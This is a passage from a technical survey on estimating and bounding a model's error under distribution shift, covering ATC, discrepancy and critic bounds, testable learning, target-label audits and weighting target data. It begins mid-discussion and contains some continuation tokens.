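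The researchers tested that last prediction by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The line explained 44% of the variation in target accuracy when the noise had the same strength in every direction, but 93% when the noise varied across directions in the same way as the images.

LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, prove related results for linear models with a penalty on large coefficients. In the simplest case, a stronger penalty shrinks all the coefficients towards zero by the same factor. This moves the squared error under S and under T in the same direction, so the two have a linear relation. For classification, they prove the weaker result that the two errors rise and fall together. The relation can differ between kinds of model. The proofs assume covariate shift, so they don't cover a change in the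 labelling rule.

Pretraining on other data can move models off the line. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, the networks stayed on the usual line for satellite images but followed a different one for wildlife photographs from new camera locations. They suggest that the wildlife results differed because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which the wildlife training set did not, and that this variety would not matter for satellite images, which are all taken from overhead.

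### Where the line vanishes or reverses

In the Camelyon17 dataset, a model must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained high after averaging each model over ten training runs, so the random seed alone does not explain it.

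Held-out accuracy and target accuracy can also be correlated without falling close to a line. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab trained about 12,000 networks with ERM on three DomainBed datasets. Held-out accuracy helped predict accuracy on the hidden domain, but networks with the same held-out accuracy still differed considerably in their accuracy on that domain.

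Models with higher held-out accuracy can also have lower target accuracy, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found on several real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Colored MNIST shows how this can happen. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. A model that uses colour instead of shape therefore gets 85% held-out accuracy rather than 75%, but its accuracy falls from 75% to 10% on the target domain, where the correlation between colour and label is reversed.

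The strength of the misleading cue has a similar effect. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the probability that colour agrees with the label in training is raised from 0.5 to 0.98, and the relation reverses in the test. As the probability rises, ERM's training accuracy climbs towards 99% and its test accuracy falls to 14%, while a model that uses only shape stays near 85% on both. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports the same pattern for photographs of trucks and buses. When the share of white trucks in training rose from 75% to 90%, the truck detection score improved on test images with the same bias but dropped by 21% on unbiased ones.

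Wrong labels can also cause a reversal, as they do in world B. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examines how noisy data can harm this kind of generalization.

### Choosing a model by its held-out score

For shifts like a rebuilt test set or satellite images from later years, the results of Miller and colleagues support the common practice of choosing the model with the best held-out score to find one that does well on the target. In DomainBed, this practice also worked better than hiding each training domain in turn and choosing the settings that did best on the hidden domains. ERM's accuracy averaged 67.0% with the first method and 63.8% with the second.

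But we cannot infer the chosen model's target accuracy from a good ranking. In the bell-curve model, a held-out accuracy of 95% corresponds to a target accuracy of 87.5% if α/γ is 0.7, and 79.5% if it is 0.5. We cannot distinguish these cases using held-out data alone. To fit the line relating held-out accuracy to target accuracy, someone has to measure the target accuracy of several models.

Teney and colleagues point out that keeping only the models with the best held-out scores means missing any model that has lower held-out accuracy but does better on the target. To find out whether the relation between held-out and target accuracy has reversed, researchers should therefore also keep some models with lower held-out scores, especially ones trained to ignore a suspicious cue, and compare them with the top-scoring model as soon as target labels become available.

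## Estimating or bounding target error from unlabelled target inputs

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model may collect thousands of scans before anyone confirms the diagnoses. An analyst can use these unlabelled scans to estimate the model's target error, or put an upper limit on it, by assuming something about the shift between the training and target populations. Every method needs such an assumption, because target accuracy is identifiable only if the target's labelling rule is identifiable, but many methods leave the assumption unstated.

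### Confidence and disagreement

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class, and the highest of these is its confidence. The simplest estimate of the target error is one minus the average confidence on the target inputs. If a model is 90% confident on half of the inputs and 60% confident on the rest, the estimate is 25%. This is correct if the model is right on 90% of the first half and 60% of the second. But a network's confidence is seldom this accurate on a new population, even after it has been adjusted to be accurate on the training distribution.

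Garg and colleagues use confidence only to sort the inputs into two groups. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps:

1. Measure the model's error on held-out examples from the training distribution.
2. Find the threshold t for which the share of those examples with confidence below t equals that error.
3. Take the share of target inputs with confidence below t as the estimate of the target error.

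Suppose a model misclassifies 8 of 100 held-out examples, and the eighth and ninth lowest confidences are 0.61 and 0.63. ATC sets the threshold at about 0.62, so that eight examples fall below it. If 230 of 1,000 target inputs have a confidence below 0.62, the estimated target error is 23%. ATC assumes only that the number of inputs below the threshold still matches the number of errors when the population changes. The inputs below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong.

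Another approach is to train a second model on the same data with a different random seed and estimate the target error as the share of target inputs on which the two models disagree. This fails when both models make the same mistakes. In world B of the running example, retraining would produce "always 1" every time, so the estimated error would be zero.

Garg and colleagues compared these methods by the average difference between estimated and true target accuracy, in percentage points:

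| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, rebuilt or redrawn images | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Handwritten digits, other collections | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Living things, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

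ATC did best in every row, but when the target contained subtypes absent from training, its estimates were still off by 11 to 18 points, too large an error for most decisions about whether to use a model.

A simplified version of their theoretical example shows when ATC works. A classifier adds up two signals. The shape of the object always favours the right answer, with a strength equally likely to be anything between 1 and 9. The background has strength 3, and it favours the right answer for 90% of training examples and the wrong one for the other 10%. The classifier errs when the background favours the wrong answer and the shape signal is below 3, which happens in 10% × 25% = 2.5% of cases. Its confidence depends on the absolute value of the total. This is below 1 only when the background favours the wrong answer and the shape signal is between 2 and 4, which also happens in 2.5% of cases,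 so ATC sets its threshold at 1.

If the background favours the wrong answer for half of the target, the true error and the estimate both rise to 12.5%. If the target's objects are also fainter, with shape signals between 1 and 3, the classifier is wrong whenever the background favours the wrong answer, so the true error is 50%. Only half of those cases have a shape signal between 2 and 3, so ATC estimates an error of 25%. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC is accurate for the first kind of change and note that it overestimates accuracy for the second.

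ATC has a different problem in the running example. In worlds A and B, a model that has learned the recorded label frequencies is 90% confident in label 1 for the common type and 56% confident for the rare type. Its held-out error is 11.7%, so ATC needs a confidence threshold with 11.7% of held-out examples below it. The closest it can get is 5%, with only the rare type below the threshold. Since 80% of target inputs are rare, ATC estimates an error of 80%. Average confidence gives an estimate of 37.2%, which is the true error in world A, but the true error in world B is 66%. Real networks have more than two levels of confidence, so ATC's threshold is rarely this crude.

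### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

How well ATC works also depends on the network. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scores that need no target labels, measuring how much of the variation in a network's accuracy across many shifted test sets each score could explain. ATC explained 99% for a vision transformer on images with simulated 3D effects such as fog, but only 41% for ConvNeXt on images with ordinary distortions such as blur. Averaged over all the networks and collections of test sets, ATC explained 89%, and the best score, the nuclear norm, explained 98%.

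The nuclear norm score is the rescaled sum of the singular values of a table of predicted probabilities, with a row for each input and a column for each class. It is high when predictions are confident and spread over all classes. With two classes, it is 1 if the model confidently assigns half of the inputs to each class, 0.71 if it confidently assigns them all to one class, and 0.5 if it gives every input even odds. A low score can therefore mean that the model wrongly favours one class, or that most of the target really belongs to one class. Deng and colleagues found that the score became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many examples as the most common one, but average confidence did not.

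Turning a score that correlates with accuracy into an estimate of accuracy requires fitting the relation between the two on labelled test sets. Deng and colleagues fitted it on artificially distorted images, and it then held fairly well for several real shifts.

They also used the scores to rank different models on a single target. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, ATC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.99 with true accuracy. On the tumour images from a new hospital in Camelyon17, where held-out accuracy had also been a poor guide, the correlation was 0.11 for ATC but 0.77 for the nuclear norm.

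*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that COT, another method in these comparisons, assumes that the class proportions hardly change between training and target. COT estimates error by measuring how far the predicted probabilities on the target are from a set of labels with probability 1, in the training proportions. In the earlier disease example, half of the study sample is sick but only 1% of the target is. For the rule "sick if the symptom is present", COT would estimate a target error of about 42%, while the true error is 10.1%.

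### The discrepancy bound

Someone who must be sure that a model is good enough may prefer an upper bound to an estimate. The best-known bound goes back to 2006 and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. It uses the distance d(S, T) and the joint error λ, which also appear in the impossibility theorems. Let g be the model in H that achieves the joint error, so that R(g, S) + R(g, T) = λ. For the 0–1 loss and any model h in H,

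R(h, T) ≤ R(g, T) + T(h ≠ g)

≤ R(g, T) + S(h ≠ g) + ½ d(S, T)

≤ R(g, T) + R(g, S) + R(h, S) + ½ d(S, T)

= R(h, S) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first line holds because, if h is wrong about an input, either g is wrong too or the two models disagree. The second holds because the rate at which any two models in H disagree differs by at most ½ d(S, T) between S and T. The third holds because, when two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

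Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, call ½ d(S, T) the discrepancy and extend it to other losses, including those for regression. They also take the maximum over pairs of models, as the proof requires. The 2006 theorem instead compares how often single models answer 1, and as printed it can fail. Suppose two features each equal 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, always agree in training and always differ on the target. If H contains only "copy the first feature" and "copy the second", each model answers 1 equally often in both populations, so the distance is zero. But if the first feature is the correct label, the second model's error rises from 0% in training to 100% on the target.

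The first two terms of the bound can be estimated from data. Held-out examples give the training risk, and unlabelled inputs from both distributions give the discrepancy, since checking whether two models agree takes no labels. Mansour and colleagues prove that the estimated discrepancy converges to the true one as both samples grow, if the model class is not too rich. Ben-David and colleagues show that computing the discrepancy requires finding the best domain classifier, the model that best separates training inputs from target inputs. This is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers, so in practice analysts train a reasonably good one instead. Doing so can underestimate the discrepancy, in which case the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold.

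The joint error cannot be measured without target labels, and the impossibility theorems described earlier show that no guarantee can omit it. Ben-David and colleagues assume it is small, because in most realistic problems the labelling rule is about equally simple in both populations.

A variant of the bound by Mansour and colleagues shows more clearly how much depends on this assumption. Let h_S and h_T be the best models in H for S and T. Then

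R(h, T) ≤ R(h_T, T) + S(h ≠ h_S) + ½ d(S, T) + S(h_S ≠ h_T)

Suppose again that the training sample has the target's mix of types, so the discrepancy is zero. ERM picks "always 1", which is h_S. If the recorded labels are correct, as in world A, "always 1" is also h_T, and the bound is 37.2%, exactly the true error. If the faulty recording system of world B produced the labels, h_T is the split rule. Its target risk is 18%, and it disagrees with "always 1" on the 80% of inputs that are rare, so the bound is 98%, while the true error is 66%. The data are the same in both cases, and only the two terms of the bound that involve h_T differ.

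Mansour and colleagues also propose reweighting the training sample to minimize the discrepancy. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, warns that this can increase the joint error by any amount. This happens in Example 8 of the impossibility paper, where the target inputs all lie in the last 1% of the line and have label 0, while the training label there is 1. Before reweighting, one threshold is wrong on 1% of the training distribution and none of the target distribution, so the joint error is 1%. After reweighting, every training example with nonzero weight has label 1 and every target input has label 0, so the joint error is 100%.

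### Bounds from a critic

The discrepancy bound is often too high to be useful. For "always 1" in the original world A, its three terms are 11.7%, 75% and 48.9%, which add up to 136%. The bound is this high partly because the discrepancy is a worst case over every pair of models in the class.

To bound the error of one given model h, it is enough to consider pairs that include h. Rosenfeld and Garg introduced a method for this in 2023, which Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, explain and refine. The analyst trains a second network, the critic, to agree with h on training inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. The bound is then

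R(h, T) ≤ R(h, S) + [T(h ≠ critic) − S(h ≠ critic)] + λ

plus a margin for sampling error, which is about 2.7 points at 95% confidence with 10,000 inputs from each distribution. It requires the critic's disagreement with h to rise from S to T by at least as much as that of g, the model that achieves the joint error. Both papers then drop λ by assuming that one labelling rule holds in both populations. In world B with the target's mix of inputs, this goes wrong. Since the inputs match, no critic can disagree with "always 1" more often on the target than in training, so the bound is 37.2% while the true error is 66%.

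Mishra and Liu found that the critic is trained both to agree and to disagree with h where training and target inputs overlap. This makes it disagree more than necessary, so the bound is too high. Their version uses a domain classifier to give less weight to disagreement on target inputs that resemble training inputs. In their experiments, this made the bounds tighter while keeping them reliable. Their version also requires h to be wrong no more often on target inputs than on training inputs where the two overlap. A recording fault like world B's would break that condition.

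Training can also produce a critic that disagrees too little, which makes the bound too low. Gradient descent cannot maximize disagreement directly, so it uses a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the existing substitutes can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data. The ideal critic disagrees with h wherever an input is more common on the target than in training. With ten classes and one of the losses they analyse, the trained critic disagrees only where the input is at least 1.8 times as common on the target. They propose a loss without this flaw, which found more disagreement in almost 80% of the cases they tested. Their analysis assumes covariate shift, so it doesn't cover wrong labels either.

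### Making the two populations look alike

The discrepancy bound seems to justify training the model on a representation in which training and target inputs look alike, as in the earlier satellite-image experiment. Ben-David and colleagues examined this for a program that tags words as nouns, verbs and so on. It learned from 100 labelled sentences of the Wall Street Journal, and the target was biomedical abstracts. The distance in the table runs from 0 to 2:

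| Representation | Training loss | Distance between the two kinds of text | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.80 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.22 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.21 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning describes each feature by how often it co-occurs with certain features that are frequent in both kinds of text. It made the two kinds hard to tell apart and gave the lowest target error. The random projection made them equally hard to tell apart, but it did so by discarding much of the information the tagger needed. Its sum of training loss and distance is lower than that of the original features, yet its target error is more than twice as high. The projection probably increased the joint error, which is missing from the table.

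*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which both measurable terms are zero but the model is wrong about every target input. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 have label 1. The joint error is zero because a different model, which predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, is always right in both populations.

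Now let the representation add 1 to every training input and subtract 1 from every target input. It can do this with a single rule, because all training inputs are at or below zero and all target inputs are above it. Both populations are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no test can tell them apart. But the training label is now 1 above 1/2, while the target label is 1 below 1/2. Any answer at any point is right for one population and wrong for the other, so

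(training error) + (target error) = 1

for every model that uses this representation. The joint error has risen from 0 to 1, and a model that fits the training data perfectly gets every target input wrong. Before the change, the discrepancy for models that answer 1 on an interval was 1 and the joint error 0. The change swapped these values, so the bound stayed at 100%, but the part that made it high is now the part that nobody can measure.

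Differences in class proportions make this kind of damage unavoidable. Suppose half of the training population is sick but only 1% of the target is, and the representation has the same distribution in both. A model that uses it must then predict "sick" for the same share q of people in both populations. Its error rate is at least |q − 50%| in the training population and at least |q − 1%| in the target, so the two error rates add up to at least 49%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound on this sum, which also covers representations that align the two populations only partly, but in this example their bound is only 14%.

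They also trained networks to recognize digits while making images from two collections look alike. In all four pairings, accuracy on the target collection rose quickly, then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept improving. The collections had different proportions of each digit, as the theory requires, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes of the decline. Without target labels, a developer would have seen only the rising training accuracy.

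### Learners that may refuse

Since the discrepancy is hard to compute, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the learner a way out. The algorithm receives labelled training examples and unlabelled target inputs. It either accepts and returns a model, or rejects and returns nothing. In the simplest setting, some model in H labels both populations perfectly, and the algorithm must meet two conditions:

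- **Soundness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm accepts, the model's target error is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the training and target inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

An algorithm could achieve soundness alone by always rejecting, or completeness alone by always accepting. If the target inputs differ from the training inputs in a harmless way, the algorithm may accept or reject. The definition assumes nothing about the target inputs.

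An ordinary two-sample test is impractical here because detecting every possible difference can take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. The algorithm needs to check only for differences that could matter to models in H. One method compares the moments of the training and target inputs, which are averages of products of up to k features, and rejects if any differ too much. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels. The squared difference between two such polynomials is a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average depends only on moments. Once enough moments match, two polynomials that are close on the training inputs are also close on the target inputs.

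Another method works for halfspaces, which are linear rules that assign the label 1 on one side of a boundary and 0 on the other. Suppose the inputs have two features, the boundary is a line through the origin, and the training data determine its direction to within 1 degree. The correct label is then uncertain only for inputs within 1 degree of the estimated line. If the training inputs are spread evenly in all directions, this region contains about 1.1% of them. The method counts the target inputs in the region and rejects if there are too many.

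The running time for d features depends heavily on the setting:

| Halfspaces | Do the labels fit a halfspace exactly? | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary through the origin | Not necessarily | Log-concave (a family that includes the normal distribution) | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Any boundary | Yes | Normal | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Any boundary | Not necessarily | Normal | d^Õ(1/ε²) |

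For ten features and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the second row comes to about 200 steps and the third to 10^100. This guarantee also makes some classes much harder to learn. Ordinary learning of convex sets takes time exponential in roughly √d, while any algorithm that meets both conditions takes time exponential in d.

When no model in H fits the labels exactly, the guarantee after acceptance is that the target error is at most a constant times λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

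The original method combines training and testing. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) separates them, so a user can train one model and then test it efficiently against each new set of target inputs. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict numbers. The running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of smooth (sigmoid) units and bounded, well-behaved training inputs. For deeper networks, it grows quickly with depth and with the required accuracy, so the result is still far from covering the networks in everyday use.

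The network results require no assumptions about the target inputs, but they require a limit on how extreme the target labels can be. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some such limit is necessary, but nobody can check from the inputs whether it holds.

### Refusing single inputs

Rejecting a whole population seems wasteful if only part of it is unfamiliar. In PQ learning, an earlier model that Goldwasser and others introduced in 2020, the classifier can decline to answer on individual inputs. It may answer incorrectly on at most a share ε of target inputs and decline at most a share ε of training inputs. The limit on declining applies to training inputs because the target may be entirely unfamiliar. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that the share declined on the target is at most ε plus the total variation distance between the two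 input distributions. In the running example, this bound is slightly more than 75%.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026) that rejecting whole target populations and declining single inputs are equally hard to do efficiently if the training inputs can have any distribution. One direction was already known. For the other, they turn an algorithm that accepts or rejects whole populations into one that declines single inputs. If the algorithm accepts, its model can answer every input. If it rejects, it can tell the training and target populations apart to some extent, and they turn this ability into a weak test for single inputs. They use the test to split the inputs into regions and run the algorithm again within regions until every region either passes or consists almost entirely of inputs from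 one population. The classifier declines the regions made up almost entirely of target inputs.

Kalai and Kanade had shown that PQ learning of even very simple rules would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Because of the equivalence, the same kind of obstacle applies to accepting or rejecting whole populations. An efficient algorithm for halfspaces therefore probably needs assumptions about the training inputs, such as the normal distribution in the table. Klivans and colleagues found that a learner can learn halfspaces efficiently, whatever the two input distributions are, if it can choose inputs and ask for their correct labels before it sees the target.

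### Shift multiaccuracy

When no model in the class fits the labels exactly, the standard guarantee after acceptance is a target error of at most opt + λ + ε, where opt is the lowest training risk in the class. If there is no shift, λ equals 2 × opt, so the bound becomes 3 × opt + ε, compared with opt + ε in ordinary learning theory.

In November 2026, Stavropoulos proposed a stricter condition for acceptance. The shift multiaccuracy error of a model h is

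SMAE(h) = largest value of [T(h ≠ f) − R(f, S)] over all models f in H

If it is at most zero, h disagrees with each candidate f on the target no more often than f disagrees with the recorded labels in training. Computing it takes only training labels and target inputs. Applying the definition to g, the model that achieves the joint error, gives

R(h, T) ≤ R(g, T) + T(h ≠ g) ≤ R(g, T) + R(g, S) + SMAE(h) = λ + SMAE(h)

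An algorithm that accepts only when SMAE(h) is at most ε therefore guarantees a target error of at most λ + ε, with no opt term. The model may have to answer partly at random to achieve this. Stavropoulos shows that the known running times still apply, and that for halfspaces with normally distributed training inputs, a broad family of algorithms, including most common ones, needs at least d^Ω(1/ε) time. The best known algorithm takes d^Õ(1/ε²) time.

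None of these tests can detect wrong labels. If the training and target inputs have the same distribution, the completeness condition requires the algorithm to accept, whatever has happened to the labels. Take the versions of worlds A and B in which the training sample has the target's mix of types, and a model that answers 1 at random for 90% of common inputs and 56% of rare ones. Its shift multiaccuracy error is zero, because it disagrees with each of the four models in H exactly as often as the recorded labels do:

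| | Target error, random model | Target error, "always 1" | Guarantee after acceptance (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 43.0% | 37.2% | 74.4% |
| World B | 46.5% | 66% | 64.8% |

The random model does somewhat worse than "always 1" if the labels are correct and much better if they are not. The algorithm accepts the random model in both cases, and the user cannot calculate the guarantee in the last column without correct target labels.

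## Collecting correctly labelled examples from the target

An analyst can estimate a fixed model's target risk by drawing inputs at random from the target population and finding their correct labels. Every example in the population must have the same chance of selection, however hard it is to label. The model's average loss on the sample is then an unbiased estimate of its target risk, and Hoeffding's inequality applies as it did to the training sample, except that the examples now come from T. Unlike the earlier methods, this approach does not require assumptions about what kind of shift occurred, whether the training and target inputs overlap, or whether the training labels are right.

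### How many labels an audit needs

For a model with true error p, the error measured on n random labels has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard deviations of p. "Always 1" has a target error of 37.2% in world A, so with 100 labels the margin is 1.96 × √(0.372 × 0.628/100), or 9.5 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality gives wider margins because it covers every possible error rate:

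| Target labels | Usual 95% margin at 37.2% error (points) | Hoeffding margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18.9 | 27.2 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 13.6 |
| 400 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

In world B, where a recording fault corrupted the rare type's training labels, the true error is 66%. An audit of 100 labels will usually measure an error between 28% and 47% in world A and between 57% and 75% in world B, so it separates the two. If "always 1" gets 13 of just 20 labels wrong, someone who had given world B a 10% probability should raise it to about 72%, whereas no amount of training data would have changed the 10%.

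Choosing between two models can take more labels than measuring the error of one. In world A, "always 1" beats the split rule by only 9.6 points on the target, and it has the lower measured error in about 85% of 100-label audits. The two models give the same answer for every common input, so labels for those inputs don't help to compare them. If two models disagree on 5% of target inputs, an analyst who only wants to know which is better can label 50 random inputs from that 5% instead of 1,000 from the whole population.

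Very low error rates also take more labels to confirm. A model that makes no mistakes on 100 random examples could still have a true error of almost 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the error is below 1% takes 299 labelled examples, and the model must get all of them right.

### A small random sample and a large biased one

An organisation with a million labelled examples may doubt that another hundred could matter. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how far the average of any sample lies from the population average:

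sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

- N is the size of the population and n the number of members in the sample, so the middle factor depends on the fraction of the population that the sample covers.
- σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population. It is zero if everyone has the same value, and then any sample gives the right answer.
- ρ is the data defect correlation. Give each member of the population a 1 if the sample includes them and a 0 if not. Then ρ is the correlation between that number and the quantity of interest.

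To derive the formula, let r be the 0-or-1 number, g the quantity and f = n/N. The sample average of g is the population average of r × g, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of g gives the covariance of r and g, divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives the formula.

Random sampling keeps ρ tiny. Its average square is 1/(N − 1), which cancels the effect of the population's size. When people select themselves, ρ has no reason to shrink as the population grows. The size of the random sample that would be equally accurate is then roughly

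effective sample size = n/(N − n) × 1/ρ²

For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimates a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. With that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are as accurate as answers from about 400 people chosen at random. If support is near 50%, the error is about 2.5 points, while the usual margin-of-error formula for random samples gives 0.06 points.

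The formula also applies to model errors, with g = 1 when the model is wrong. Suppose the target population in world A has a million members, and someone has correct labels for 100,000 of them, of which 95% are of the common type. The measured error of "always 1" is then 11.7% instead of 37.2%, which corresponds to ρ = −0.18 and an effective sample size of about 4.

Meng points out that nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it has r = 1. It takes an outside benchmark, and these are rare. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, had one in the official count of US adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose. They compared it with three online surveys:

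| Survey | Responses | How it found people | Error by mid-May 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Households with a known mobile number or email address | 14 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Panel recruited by post from random addresses | 4.2 |

Delphi-Facebook's effective sample size was below 10 in April 2021, and by May the Household Pulse's was more than 99% smaller than its actual sample size. The 95% interval from Axios-Ipsos contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The official figure may also have been somewhat wrong, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming it had errors of 5% and 10%.

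Weighting did not remove the large surveys' errors. Delphi-Facebook did not weight by education or race, which explains part of its error, but the Household Pulse weighted by both and was still more than ten points too high in late May. Political views and rural residence, which neither survey weighted for, may explain some of the rest. Reweighting one March wave of Axios-Ipsos by only age and gender, a rough imitation of Delphi-Facebook's method, gave an estimate 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Delphi-Facebook at about that time. How a survey recruited people therefore seems to have mattered more than how it weighted their answers.

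*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* made a similar comparison in India and found an average error of 37% for a survey with a median of 25,000 responses and 14% for one with 2,700. But small surveys can be inaccurate too. Two of three other small or medium-sized US surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure.

### Training on both samples

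Target labels can also help to train the model. The simplest approach adds them to the training sample, but a hundred examples among a hundred thousand have almost no influence. A weighted objective gives the analyst control over this:

α × (average loss on the n target examples) + (1 − α) × (average loss on the m training examples)

With α = 0 the learner uses only the training sample, and with α = 1 only the target sample. Simply pooling the two sets α to n/(n + m). In the running example with 100 target labels and 100,000 training labels, the learner picks the better of "always 1" and the split rule this often:

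| Weight α on the target sample | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1% (pooling) | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 99% | 100% |
| 50% | 87% | 100% |
| 100% | 86% | 100% |

A weight of 5% does better across the two worlds than using either sample alone. The training sample slightly favours "always 1", which is enough to outweigh most chance fluctuations in 100 target labels but not the large difference in world B.

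For the general case, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, restate a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. Let ĥ minimize the weighted objective and let h_T be the best model in H for the target. With high probability,

R(ĥ, T) ≤ R(h_T, T) + 4√K × √(α²/n + (1 − α)²/m) + 2(1 − α)D

K grows with the richness of the model class and the confidence required. D measures how far apart the two distributions are and equals half the distance d(S, T) plus the joint error λ. The middle term is the sampling error, which is large if a small sample gets a large weight. The last term is the error added by relying on the training sample.

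The α that minimizes this bound depends on a threshold, n₀ = 4K/D². With n₀ or more target labels, the best α is 1 and the learner should ignore the training sample. With fewer,

α = n/(n + m) × [1 + m/√(n₀(n + m) − nm)]

For n = 100 and n₀ = 400, this gives:

| Training examples | Best α | Weight of one target example relative to one training example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 3.3 |
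| 100,000 | 1.9% | 20 |

As the training sample grows, it should get more of the total weight, but each of its examples should get less weight. Doubling D divides the threshold by four, so if the distributions are far apart, even a modest target sample is better used alone.

These weights minimize an upper bound, so the best weights in practice can differ. In De Silva and colleagues' image experiments, the best α was often very close to 1 but never exactly 1, so the shifted data always helped a little when weighted well. The formula also can't be calculated from unlabelled data, because D includes the joint error. Practitioners usually try several values of α and compare the resulting models on labelled target examples kept out of training.

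### When extra training data hurts

If the learner simply pools the data, a few shifted examples can help while many do harm. De Silva and colleagues show this with a classifier that places a boundary halfway between the average inputs of two classes. There are 100 target examples, the inputs within each class have a standard deviation of 10, and the shifted examples have all moved by 1.6. If x is the shifted share of the pooled sample, the expected squared error of the boundary is approximately

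(1.6x)² + (1 − x)

The first term comes from the shift, and the second is the sampling error, which falls as the sample grows. The total is 1 with no shifted examples. It falls to 0.90, close to its minimum, with 28 shifted examples, returns to 1 with 64, and reaches 2.2 with a thousand.

Neural networks behaved similarly. In a task of telling upright birds from upright cats, adding slightly rotated images always helped, but adding images rotated by 60 or 135 degrees helped only in small numbers and hurt in large ones. Pretraining, varied image distortions and careful tuning lowered the error, but it still rose as the number of shifted images grew. Weighting examples by source prevented that rise, although the learner has to know which examples are shifted. The effect of weighting is somewhat surprising, because Byrd and Lipton found that weights lose their effect in networks that fit every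 example. De Silva and colleagues suggest that the weights still matter because the training loss never quite reaches zero.

*Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) treats the shift as random, with no systematic direction, so the average over m training examples has a variance of about (1/m + δ²)σ², where δ measures the size of the shift. However large m becomes, the sample is worth at most 1/δ² target examples. With δ = 0.1 that limit is 100, so adding an unlimited training sample to 100 target labels is only as useful as adding 100 more target labels, and the best α is one half. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) adds that importance weights can make results worse under a purely random shift, because they fit unpredictable fluctuations.

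Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, consider a more favourable case, in which the best model for the training distribution is also the best for the target. They describe the usefulness of training data by a transfer exponent t. Without label noise, and ignoring constants, the excess target error is then the smaller of

(v/m)^(1/t) and v/n

where v is the VC dimension of the model class. With v = 10 and t = 2, a training sample of 100,000 is worth 1,000 target labels. If t is below 1, training examples are worth more than target examples, which can happen when they cluster near the boundary between the classes.

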